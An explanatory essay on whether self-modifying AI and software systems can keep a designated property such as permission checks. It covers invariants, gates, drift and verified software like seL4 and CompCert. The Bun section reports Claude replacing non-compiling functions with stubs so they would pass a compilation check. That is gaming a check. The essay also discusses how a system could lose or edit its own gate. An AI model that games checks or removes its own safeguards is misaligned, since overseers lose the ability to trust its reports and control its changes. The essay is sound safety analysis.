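# Whether complex self-modifying systems can preserve a designated property over time

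## What it means for a changing system to keep a property

A self-modifying system can change its own code, parameters or decision rules, or build a successor that takes over its work. Several research groups have built such systems from language models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort them by what they rewrite: some agents revise only their prompts, others build up a library of skills or adjust a model's weights, and a few edit the code that organises their own work. The people responsible for such a system usually want some feature of it to outlast the changes, such as respecting access permissions or pursuing a given goal. The feature they pick in advance is the designated property. Whether a complex system can keep a designated property through many rewrites is an open question, and software engineering, mathematical logic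 and decision theory each supply part of an answer. People discussing it can easily misunderstand one another, because "keeping" a property can mean several things.

### A toy assistant and three kinds of stability

An assistant program might manage a company's files. It must have permission at the moment it takes any protected action, such as deleting a shared folder. This requirement is the designated property. The assistant may also rewrite itself to run faster. Version 0 queries a permission service before every protected action. Version 1 stores the service's answer and queries it again only when a counter on the user's access token (the digital pass that identifies the user) has changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They had language models optimise small programs of this sort and then tracked what the optimised programs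 did.

A program can be "stable" in three senses. Storage stability means the stored bits stay the same. Behavioural stability means an unaltered program keeps behaving as it did. Property stability means the designated property survives changes to the program.

Storage stability can hold while behavioural stability fails. Suppose the company introduces delegated permission, under which an employee may delete a folder only while the employee's manager holds the same right. When the manager loses the right, so does the employee, but the counter on the employee's token does not change. Version 1 now deletes folders it has no permission to delete, although every bit of it is the same. In a narrow sense its behaviour is also the same, since it still turns the same inputs into the same outputs. But those outputs now have a different effect, and permission concerns effects. When Zhang, Wang and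 colleagues introduced a change like this after four rounds of optimisation, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised were unsafe, although all of them had passed the earlier tests. Unmodified copies of the original program stayed correct. The result depended heavily on the optimiser, as the programs that Qwen3 Coder had edited remained safe.

Behavioural stability can hold while property stability fails. If the company's rules stay the same, version 0 will check permission before each protected action for as long as anyone runs it. But version 0 may rewrite itself, and it produces a version 2 that trusts each stored answer for an hour. A user loses a right at 10:05, and version 2 still acts on it at 10:30. Version 0 behaved consistently while it ran, but that was not evidence about how its replacement would behave. Conversely, a version written in a different programming language,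 with no line in common with version 0, could still query the service every time. The case for treating long-lived software as a precedent relies mostly on storage and behavioural stability, so it needs a further argument to establish property stability.

### Invariants, from steps to versions

Computer scientists have a standard method for showing that a property lasts through any number of steps without examining the steps one at a time. They look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step leaves true. Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy*, use the form of the idea that serves for proving safety. Write P for the property and I for the invariant. Then:

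- Initiation: I holds in every starting state.
- Consecution: if I holds before a permitted step, it holds after the step.
- Sufficiency: wherever I holds, P holds.

If all three are true, I holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on, and P holds along with it. The same argument works for any number of steps, which makes the method attractive for a system that may change thousands of times.

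P itself often cannot serve as the invariant, as a small token game from Frenkel and colleagues shows. A dealer and two players may each hold a token, and the second player starts without one. If the game is active, the dealer can hand a token to the first player. The first player can always pass a token to the second. If the game is inactive, the dealer can pick up a token at will. The property P, that all three never hold tokens at once, is true of every game played from a legal start. But suppose the game is inactive and both players hold tokens while the dealer does not. P holds in this position but fails one step later if the dealer picks up a token. Play can never reach this position from a legal start, but P alone does not exclude it. Researchers call such a position a counterexample to induction, a term that *CIll* (2026) defines in the same way. The proof therefore needs a stronger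 condition: either the game is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has none. Every step preserves this condition, and it implies P. According to *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), hardware engineers routinely find that complex properties fail consecution, the requirement that every step preserve the property, until someone adds auxiliary facts.

The definition carries over from the steps of one program to a sequence of versions. Let v0 be the first version, and let each later version result from a change the system was permitted to make. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) models this with a function that takes each program to the next. In this model, the system changes by switching programs, while each version stays fixed. P now describes a whole version ("this version never performs a protected action without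 permission"). Consecution now requires that if I holds of a version v, and the system may replace v with w, then I holds of w.

This leaves invariants at two levels. Inside version 1, P depends on an inner invariant about its running state: as long as the counter has not changed, the stored answer matches the answer the service would give now. Version 0 needs no such condition because it stores nothing. The versions need not share an inner invariant, as long as each has one strong enough to guarantee P. Delegated permission made version 1's inner invariant false without any self-modification, so a full statement of the outer invariant has to include its assumptions about the environment.

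Whether a change counts as a step within one version of a system or as a new version depends partly on how the system is described. *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) proposes taking an ordinary program with loops, whose invariants are well understood, rewriting each loop as self-modification, and seeing what happens to the invariants. This would test how much the distinction between steps and versions matters.

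### Why the invariant must cover the gate

Consecution refers to permitted changes, and the gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, model it as a program that receives the current system and a candidate and always halts with a yes or a no. They study improvement, so they call a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. When the goal is to preserve a designated property, a sound gate never accepts a change that breaks the property, and a complete gate never rejects an acceptable change.

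Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. As Moser and colleagues point out, a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. The reject-everything gate would keep the toy assistant at version 0, which is slow and well behaved. Soundness also applies only to changes, so if delegated permission has already made version 1 unsafe, a gate that rejects every proposal leaves the unsafe program running. Zhang, Wang and colleagues observed this when the current program and all its proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left the failed program running, while a rule that restored the original program restored safety.

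Suppose the assistant produces a version 4 that checks permission correctly but, for speed, has dropped its gate, the code that reviews proposed rewrites. P holds of version 4, but the next rewrite might skip the check for small files, and nothing would stop it. Version 4 is thus a counterexample to induction among versions. As in the token game, the solution is to strengthen the invariant, which must require both that the version checks permission and that its gate is intact.

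"Intact" needs a careful definition. A gate that checks only for P would have accepted version 4, because version 4 satisfies P. The gate must also reject changes that damage the gate, which seems to make the invariant circular, since it refers to a gate that is itself defined by the invariant. The simplest way to avoid this is to fix the gate as one particular program, g. The invariant is then that the current version satisfies P and that g decides on every change to it. Someone has to show, once, that any candidate g accepts will satisfy P and keep g as the gate. This means g can never improve. If designers want the system to be able to replace g, then g must be able to evaluate other gates correctly. Bukatin calls the general difficulty the transitivity problem. A system may preserve an invariant and still produce a successor that is less strict about its own successors, so the invariants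 must also cover how invariants are maintained.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) warned of a related problem. A malicious user of a shared computer could modify the operating system to switch off the controls meant to restrain that user. A self-modifying program can do the same without malice, because it may be able to edit its own controls. Version 4, for example, lost its gate because of a change that made the program faster.

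Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove as a corollary that if a program can rewrite every region of its own source, some sequence of edits reaches any safety rule in that source, and some sequence reaches the evaluator that guards the rule. They conclude that unconditional preservation requires a boundary outside the program, such as hardware, a separate runtime or an institution. The proof shows less than this might suggest, because it runs the program with an evaluator that accepts everything. It therefore establishes which edits are possible, whereas an invariant concerns the edits that the gate permits. If g is sound for the strengthened invariant, and every edit passes through g, the dangerous sequence never begins. An outside boundary still seems worth having, because it protects against either assumption being wrong.

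Recent designs prevent the system from changing the gate. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, recommends protecting the safety requirements and an independent evaluator from the procedure that makes the improvements. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes an agent runtime in which the self-improving part can write only policy rules. It can tighten those rules on its own, but a human must approve any loosening. Every action requires a single-use token from one control mechanism. Soni reports that the core safety invariants held unchanged through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. This is encouraging evidence that invariants can survive growth under a fixed gate, but weaker evidence about self-modification, because the releases were development work on the runtime and the exhaustive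 check of the core covered a simplified model with 291 reachable states.

### What may change, and what kind of property has to last

How much the invariant must cover depends on what the system is allowed to change. Even a system restricted to changing its parameters can break P. In the toy assistant, raising a single parameter, the lifetime of a stored answer, from zero to an hour is enough. Code changes can break P in more ways, and changes to the gate can remove the means of catching failures.

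If the gate judges proposals by how well they serve the current goal, editing the goal also edits the gate. This would happen if the assistant's goal shifted from "finish the user's tasks quickly, with permission" to "finish the user's tasks quickly". The usual term for keeping a goal through self-modification is reflective stability. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) defines a property as reflectively stable if the AI preserves it when given the choice to modify itself. Reflective stability concerns what the system would choose, while an invariant concerns what the permitted changes allow, and a property could last for either reason. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds the way the system learns as a further target. An agent that can alter how it updates, or which edits it accepts, may perform well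 in the short run while later correction becomes less effective.

Some properties are much easier to preserve than others. A textual property concerns how the program is written, while a semantic property concerns what it does. For instance, it is a textual property that a call to the permission service comes before every delete command. A simple scan can check this, but one version of the program could make the call and ignore the result, and another could delete only with permission but check for it somewhere else. P is semantic, and Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure that always correctly determines whether a program has a given semantic property.

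A property may also be exact or approximate. Bukatin expects that many of the invariants people want will hold only approximately, and that whether they hold will often be a matter of degree. An approximate condition can be met at every step and still fail over many steps, because small losses compound. If each version must do at least 99.9% as well as its predecessor, performance can still fall to about 37% of the original level over a thousand versions. Comparing every candidate with version 0 would prevent this particular decline.

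Drift is the gradual loss of a property over many changes, none of which need look like a failure. If the property is exact, the environment does not change, and the gate is sound for the strengthened invariant, then by induction drift cannot occur. It can occur when the property allows some tolerance, the environment changes, or the gate measures a proxy for the property.

Moser and colleagues give an example in which a stand-in measure improves while the property it stands for declines. A program is tested on twenty tasks with a time limit. At first it can solve all twenty, but too slowly to count, so it scores zero. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates, it scores ten but can solve only ten tasks. The gate was sound and complete for the timed score in every round, and nobody tried to deceive it. An occasional test with a longer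 limit would have exposed the loss. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports a similar problem in practice, where an agent's performance declined as it accumulated rules that had each passed validation. Each validation round checked at most two protected cases, so damage elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

Bukatin conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain when changes are gradual. He suggests running new components slowly at first, or installing them in only a few copies of the system. Small changes are easier to reason about and give the existing system time to react. But they can also add up to drift, so making changes gradually helps only if something tracks their cumulative effect.

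The last distinction is between a property that stays fixed and one that is itself revised. Bukatin holds that nobody can write down the invariants of a rapidly developing system once and keep them; the system has to discover and refine them together with the people and other parties affected. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, likewise treats moderated change in goals as an alternative to strict stability. By contrast, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that the standard of safety must stay fixed while the evidence for meeting it is renewed at each change, because every system would pass a standard that shifted along with its conduct.

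The two positions are more similar than they look, because both would keep something constant. When the company introduced delegated permission, it kept the rule "act only with permission" and changed the definition of permission. Bukatin wants the process of revising the invariants to be fair and remain fair. In effect, he applies the designated property to the way the rule may change instead of to the rule itself. This is less precise, because he leaves "fair" to be worked out, and a gate cannot check for fairness until someone defines it.

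Research on this question is recent. In early 2024 Bukatin found plenty of work on invariants of conventional software and almost none on systems that modify themselves. The exceptions were a series of studies from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which in his view had concentrated too heavily on one obstacle from logic, and a 1995 paper by Yuan Chongyi on self-modifying nets, an extension of a standard model of concurrent processes. He asked about this on the forum LessWrong in *What is known about invariants in self-modifying systems?*, noting that Google Scholar listed four citations to the 1995 paper, and the replies gave him no additional references. Work from 2026 has since supplied definitions, impossibility results and small test systems. For systems that also revise their own method of improvement, *Who Improves the Robot?* still finds only limited evidence on whether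 safety carries over from one revision to the next.

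## The argument from software stability and the record behind it

Some people take the long service of ordinary software as grounds for optimism about self-modifying AI. Written out, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Code runs on nearly deterministic hardware, so the same program with the same inputs does the same thing every time.
2. Engineers have built software and chips that keep exact properties for years.
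3. A self-modifying AI is software.
4. So a self-modifying AI can also keep a designated property.

"Can" is ambiguous in the conclusion. It may mean only that some possible design would keep the property, or it may mean that a system built in the ordinary way probably would. One good example strongly supports the first claim, but the second depends on how often software preserves such a property and whether the software that does so resembles a system that rewrites itself.

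### The published versions

The best-known defence of the possibility claim comes from a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was answering critics who thought that any sufficiently powerful AI could edit its own source code and so break its designers' constraints. Part of his answer was that an AI able to change its goals need not want to. It might still change them by mistake, and he used the example of computer chips to address that possibility.

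A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct in advance. A human chooses the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program generates a formal proof, and a simple verifier checks every line. Yudkowsky argued that length does not make such a proof less reliable, because the verifier checks the ten-billionth step as strictly as the tenth. He suggested that an AI could combine inventiveness with this kind of checking whenever it altered its own code, and called this "one way a true AI might remain knowably stable in its goals". An AI that proved each successor sound would produce a very long chain of proofs, but by his argument the length alone would be no reason to doubt them.

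In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) put more weight on the hardware. They argued that because a chip is an almost perfectly deterministic environment, designers may be able to make strong guarantees about an agent's motivations, including how the agent rewrites itself. They did not expect guarantees about outcomes, but an agent that fails at a task can try again, whereas a bad rewrite may leave no second chance. They therefore held that the AI may have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic one.

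Both texts are more careful than the four-line argument, since they use "might" and "may" and rely on proof rather than the track record of everyday software. The chip shows that engineers can establish an exact property of one very large artefact, but it is an odd precedent for self-modification because it stops changing once it leaves the factory. Yudkowsky also conjectured that an AI could establish such a property again for every successor, but he said that the chapter would not explore this in detail.

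### What deterministic hardware contributes

The computer scientist David Parnas considered a version of the hardware premise in *Software Aging* (1994). A mathematician might object that software cannot age, because a program is a mathematical object and, if it is correct today, will still be correct in a hundred years. Parnas agreed but thought this was irrelevant, because the program's users will want something different by then.

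The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, because of code that its engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a routine in the guidance unit that converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one. The engineers had protected four of seven such conversions against overflow. They left the other three unprotected to save processor time, having concluded that those values could not grow too large. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran identical code, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data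 and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The routine did nothing useful on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had kept it partly because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The code behaved just as it would have on the old rocket, given the same numbers. Deterministic execution guarantees that the same inputs produce the same result, whether or not that result is correct.

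"The same inputs" also recur less reliably than the premise suggests, because the inputs to a real system include timing. NASA called off the first attempt to launch the Space Shuttle, in April 1981, when the backup flight computer failed to synchronise with the four primary ones. In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981), John Garman, a NASA software engineer, traced the failure to earlier changes to the start-up code. These had left a 1 in 67 chance that the primary computers would start with their clocks slightly out of step, so every test start could easily have gone well.

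Determinism still matters to the argument because it makes tests repeatable and lets a proof about code apply to a machine, but it does not explain why chips multiply correctly. Yudkowsky's better explanation, in the same chapter, is that nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do, so engineers choose designs they can understand. A self-modifying AI would have to keep choosing such designs, although designs that are hard to understand may often perform better.

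### How often changes break working software

The premise about the engineering record is true of some software. We can only learn how typical that software is by looking at programs that people kept changing.

In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. The number of modules grew roughly linearly, but the number that each release affected grew exponentially. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), Lehman distinguished programs that a formal specification defines completely from programs embedded in a human activity, such as running a bank. He proposed several laws for the embedded kind. Such a program must keep changing or become steadily less useful, and its structure deteriorates as it changes unless somebody works to prevent it. He later added that its quality will seem to decline unless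 people rigorously maintain it. These laws are qualitative and came from few systems. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found in 2000 that Linux had grown faster than Lehman's work would predict, so growth, at least, need not slow as a system ages.

Parnas argued from experience, without a sample, that software ages for two reasons. One is failing to update a program as needs change. The other, which he called "ignorant surgery", is letting people change a program without understanding the ideas behind its design. Each such change makes the program harder to understand, so later changes are more likely to go wrong.

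*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) gives rough figures for how often bug fixes go wrong, based on samples from Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system that had been evolving for 12 years. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were wrong and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parallel tasks run, 39% of the fixes were wrong. Among the incorrect fixes, 43% led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never before touched the files involved, which gives some support to Parnas's diagnosis.

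These rates overstate how often a change destroys a property that held before, because a fix also counts as incorrect if it only partly removes the original bug. Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, counted only new defects. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a practitioner's commentary on the operating-system study, quotes his estimate that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and that the figure has passed 20% in very complex, poorly structured programs. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examined cases in which the repair of one regression, a feature that used to work and stopped, caused another regression. Some bugs are not introduced by any edit to the source code, and Rodríguez-Pérez, Serebrenik and colleagues compiled a set of these.

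The Shuttle's flight software is the strongest evidence on the other side, despite the trouble in 1981. Charles Fishman reported in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) that the latest three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had one known error apiece, and that the latest eleven had 17 between them. He estimated that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000. The group that maintained the software employed 260 people. Its specification for adding satellite navigation, which changed 6,366 lines, ran to 2,500 pages.

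Complex software can change repeatedly and stay very close to its specification. The Shuttle group managed this by devoting an extraordinary amount of human attention to each line. Even then, it averaged more than one error per version, which is excellent for a spacecraft but far from a million consecutive changes without a catastrophe. Most software errors are harmless compared with a catastrophe, so comparing the raw numbers overstates the gap, though nobody has measured by how much.

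### A million new lines in eleven days

The rewriting of Bun in May 2026 is a counterexample of sorts to the view that reliability under change requires slowness, which the Shuttle record might seem to support. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic, which bought it. He used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 64 instances of Claude working at once. Some wrote code, and at least two others reviewed each change with instructions to assume it was wrong. The work took 11 days and cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

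Bun's existing test suite was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig version. On one Linux system it made nearly 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on every platform, and confirmed that no test had been skipped or deleted. The Rust version soon went into use. Willison (2026), a software developer, found it when he inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

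By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, a low rate for a complete translation. The same release fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. In one case, an operation was written inside a check on its result. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves the equivalent line, including the operation, out of the version shipped to users. The feature therefore worked on developers' machines and broke for some users. In another case, the port left a temporary value of 64 where the original had used a much larger number. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. The lower limit then exposed an old off-by-one error in the Zig code,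 which Claude had copied because it reproduced the original's behaviour faithfully.

The gate itself had flaws. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude at one stage replaced functions that would not compile with stubs, placeholders that do no work. The stubs would have passed a compilation check, so that check was unsound as a gate for working software. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions, and the practice stopped within hours. One test in the suite was incomplete as a gate, because it rejected an improvement. It required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file without trouble, so it failed.

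The port weakens one objection to the argument from software, that only slow human work can carry exact behaviour across a large change. But it is a limited model of self-modification. The 6,778 commits (saved sets of edits) amount to one large step between working versions, not 6,778 successive versions that each kept the property, because none of the new code worked at first. The tests stayed fixed throughout, the old program remained available for comparison, and an engineer watched the process for most of the 11 days. Claude Code ran the port and now runs on the result, which brings the case closer to self-modification than it first appears, but the model that wrote the code did not change.

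### A flaw that survived years of maintenance

PHP, a programming language, is older and far more widely used. Some 70% of websites use it, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Researchers at OpenAI, Google's Wiz and the security firm Calif had found the flaws with the help of AI models.

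The more thoroughly documented flaw arose when a request used up its permitted memory. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains that PHP's memory allocator would jump straight out of the function that needed more memory and back to the code that handles requests. The interrupted function might already have made a data structure accessible to the rest of PHP before filling it in completely. When PHP then cleaned up after the request, it processed the half-built structure as though it were complete. An attacker could choose the moment of interruption by, for instance, sending a form upload with an enormous number of headers. PHP's deterministic behaviour helped the attacker, because the attack depended on a predictable failure, and one temporary defence was to remove the memory limit altogether.

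PHP was safe only if every function that requested memory kept its data consistent at every point where the request might fail. As Daubois observes, nobody could ensure this across so much code. The repair, which changed 390 files, removes the jump. PHP now records that the memory limit has been crossed, lets the function finish, and stops at the next safe point.

The same jump exists in the memory routine of PHP 5.3, released in 2009, although Daubois has seen no working attack on versions that old. There had been warnings. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the researcher Stefan Esser found a related attack through the memory limit in 2004, and that a bug report from 2020 described a symptom that seemed harmless. In 2024 PHP had its first external security audit in years. It lasted two months and, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit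 Results* (2025), had to concentrate on the most critical parts of the code for lack of money. While fixing an issue the audit had found, a developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem.

The security team did not fix it then. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody had a working attack, that more concrete problems took priority, and that every possible fix risked breaking something else. The team decided by consensus and kept stalling. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". The work became urgent only on 11 August 2026, when Calif and OpenAI separately reported the root cause and Calif showed that an attacker could exploit it.

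This case is weak evidence that changes destroy properties, because the unsafe jump was there from an early stage and PHP never had the property to lose. It is better evidence that the record can mislead. Anyone listing dependable long-lived software in 2025 could reasonably have included PHP, and would have counted years without a known disaster as years in which the property held.

AI assistance may shrink this blind spot. Calif used generally available models and found a way in within a few days. But it had expected to find nothing critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI, and it credits its success more to knowing PHP's history than to the model it used. Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed properly. In 2024, heise online's *Security updates* reported that an earlier patch for a different critical PHP flaw was insufficient and that the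 maintainers had to fix the flaw again.

### From maintained software to software that maintains itself

The examples used to support the argument are partly selected for success. Writers cite the Shuttle software because it was exceptional, as Fishman's comparison with 5,000 errors in ordinary programs shows. Chips also fail. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor was found to divide certain numbers incorrectly, and the company set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. This selection does little harm to the claim that preservation is possible, which needs only one genuine success, but it badly weakens the claim that preservation is probable. Estimating that probability requires counting the failures as well as the successes.

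A more serious difference is that the successes all had maintainers outside the program. The Shuttle's flight software stayed correct because an organisation kept correcting it, and that organisation did not run on the code it was correcting. Lehman's laws allow for this, since they predict decline unless somebody maintains the software. In a self-modifying AI, the maintainer is part of what changes, so Bukatin's transitivity problem applies, in which one revision that makes the AI less careful can weaken all the later ones.

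A defender of the argument can reply that an AI may maintain software much better than people do. Many incorrect fixes in the operating-system study came from developers who did not know the code, and an AI could read all of it before every change. The Bun port gives this reply some support, since Claude did nearly all the writing and most of the reviewing. But better maintenance lowers the rate of errors and does not provide a standard for judging them. In the Bun project, that standard came from outside Claude, through tests it had not written and an engineer who recognised that stubs were not a solution. The reply therefore works best for a system that cannot edit its own gate and tests, which is a narrower claim than the original conclusion about self-modifying software in general.

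The record also measures stability in years, but the number and size of the changes matter more. A chip that has worked for twenty years has had no design changes. Eleven Shuttle versions are evidence about eleven rounds of very cautious revision. An AI might go through eleven revisions in an afternoon, before users had time to report what went wrong in the first. That speed need not be dangerous if checking speeds up equally, but much of the checking in ordinary software consists of waiting for somebody to run into a problem, which is hard to speed up.

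Waiting works only for failures that people can see. When Bun printed a package name with a stray letter at the end, users could report it and the team could fix it. Continual correction of visible failures is a large part of why mature software seems so stable. But users would have no reason to report a permission check that fails only in rare circumstances, or a changed goal that leads to the same behaviour as the old one in every situation the system has met so far. Sumner's count of 19 covers only known regressions, so it would miss any that have no visible symptom.

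Engineers can make some silent failures visible. Since the port, Bun's team has continuously run programs that feed generated input to its parsers. After 100 billion runs, these had led to about 15 proposed fixes. The method works because a machine can easily recognise a crash. To test in the same way whether a system respects permissions, somebody would first have to write down which actions count as violations, including under rules that the company has not yet introduced. It is harder still to specify what the machine should look for when testing whether a system has kept a goal. PHP's maintainers had a clearer target than either, a suspected memory error in a known part of the code, but they took two years to treat it as urgent and did so only once there was a working attack.

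## What a correctness proof guarantees

A correctness proof covers every run of a program, including runs nobody has tried, so it is a natural way to protect a property whose loss might go unnoticed. But it shows only that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, under certain assumptions about the surrounding hardware and software. The specification and the assumptions can each be wrong even if the proof is valid.

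### A proof about six lines of code

The usual building block is the Hoare triple, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. It consists of a precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition. If the precondition holds before the code runs, and the code finishes, then the postcondition holds afterwards. This code looks for the largest number in a list `a` with `n` entries:

```
m = a[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
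    if a[i] > m:
        m = a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The precondition is that n is at least 1. The postcondition is that m is at least as large as every entry. The proof connects them with a loop invariant, which states that i is no greater than n and m is at least as large as each of the first i entries. This holds when the loop starts, because i is 1 and m is the first entry. Each round compares m with the next entry and keeps the larger, so the invariant still holds when i goes up by one. Because i rises every round, the loop eventually stops, when i is no longer less than n. The invariant then implies that i equals n, so the first i entries are the whole list and the postcondition holds. In a machine-checked proof, a program confirms each of these steps.

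The theorem does not apply to an empty list, which violates the precondition. A less obvious weakness is that the postcondition does not require m to be one of the entries. If someone adds a last line, `m = m + 1`, the program no longer finds the largest entry, but m is still at least as large as every entry (ignoring overflow), so the altered program also has a valid proof. Running the original code would not have revealed the omission, because that code meets the missing requirement anyway.

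### The seL4 kernel

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) applied this kind of reasoning to the kernel of an operating system, the part that has unlimited control of the hardware. Their kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. They wrote two specifications of its behaviour, an abstract one that describes what each system call does and a more detailed one that a computer can execute. They then used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that the C code does only what the detailed specification permits, and that the detailed specification permits only what the abstract one permits. The C code therefore never departs from the abstract specification. Among other things, it never crashes or gets stuck in a system call. The model lets user programs do anything, so the result holds even when they are buggy or malicious.

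Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and a port to another processor. Most were simple slips such as typing errors, though many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

Klein and colleagues' theorem assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware, cache handling and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. Together with the specification and the proof-checking software, these make up the trusted base, which is everything the proof takes for granted. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reduced the trusted base in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* by proving that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access controls. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating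 System Kernel* lists further extensions, including to other processors.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and research that others could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take only six person-years.

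For a system that keeps changing, the cost of repairing a proof matters more than the cost of the first one. Klein and colleagues could not measure this systematically, but they recorded what happened when they changed the kernel during the project:

| Change | Size of the change | Cost of repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations with no visible effect | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
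| A system call combining a few existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of existing prototype code modified, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The last change was small but took 17% of the original proof effort. It made the kernel create and delete permissions at points where it never had before, which broke invariants that many other proofs relied on. The effort a change requires therefore depends mostly on how many invariants it breaks, and the number of edited lines is a poor guide. Around 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof went into invariants. However, a verified kernel needs no fixes for implementation errors, and such fixes are a major source of new bugs in ordinary operating systems.

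### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language people write into one a processor runs. This makes a verified compiler a closer precedent for self-modification than a verified kernel, because its whole job is to rewrite programs while keeping something the same. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the language C. Its central theorem concerns a source program S, the compiled program C and an observable behaviour B:

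If the compiler successfully translates a source program S into compiled code C, and S has behaviour B, and B is not an error such as reading past the end of an array, then C also has behaviour B.

"Behaviour" here means whether the program terminates and what input and output it performs. So if protected actions are part of the program's input and output, and the source program never performs one without permission, the compiled program never does either. The compiler needs no specification of the permission rule for this to hold. The version Leroy describes rewrites each program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, and the whole sequence preserves behaviour because every pass does. Like the gate that rejects everything, a compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless.

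CompCert can safely use some algorithms that have not been proved correct. One pass assigns the program's variables to the processor's few registers, which is hard to do but easy to check. Leroy left the assignment algorithm unproved, but wrote a small checker and proved that it accepts only correct assignments. If the algorithm makes a mistake, compilation stops. A self-modifying system could work the same way, with an untrusted part proposing changes and a proved checker accepting or rejecting them. The checker would have to reject some good proposals, because no checker can recognise every pair of programs that behave alike.

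CompCert is still a limited precedent, because it preserves all of a program's observable behaviour. A system that rewrites itself to become more capable is meant to change most of its behaviour and keep one feature of it, so it needs a theorem about that feature. CompCert also does not rewrite itself, since its developers add each optimisation and its proof by hand. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that the proof and code grew from 42,000 lines and three person-years to 50,000 lines and four person-years. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* reports that they had reached about 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018.

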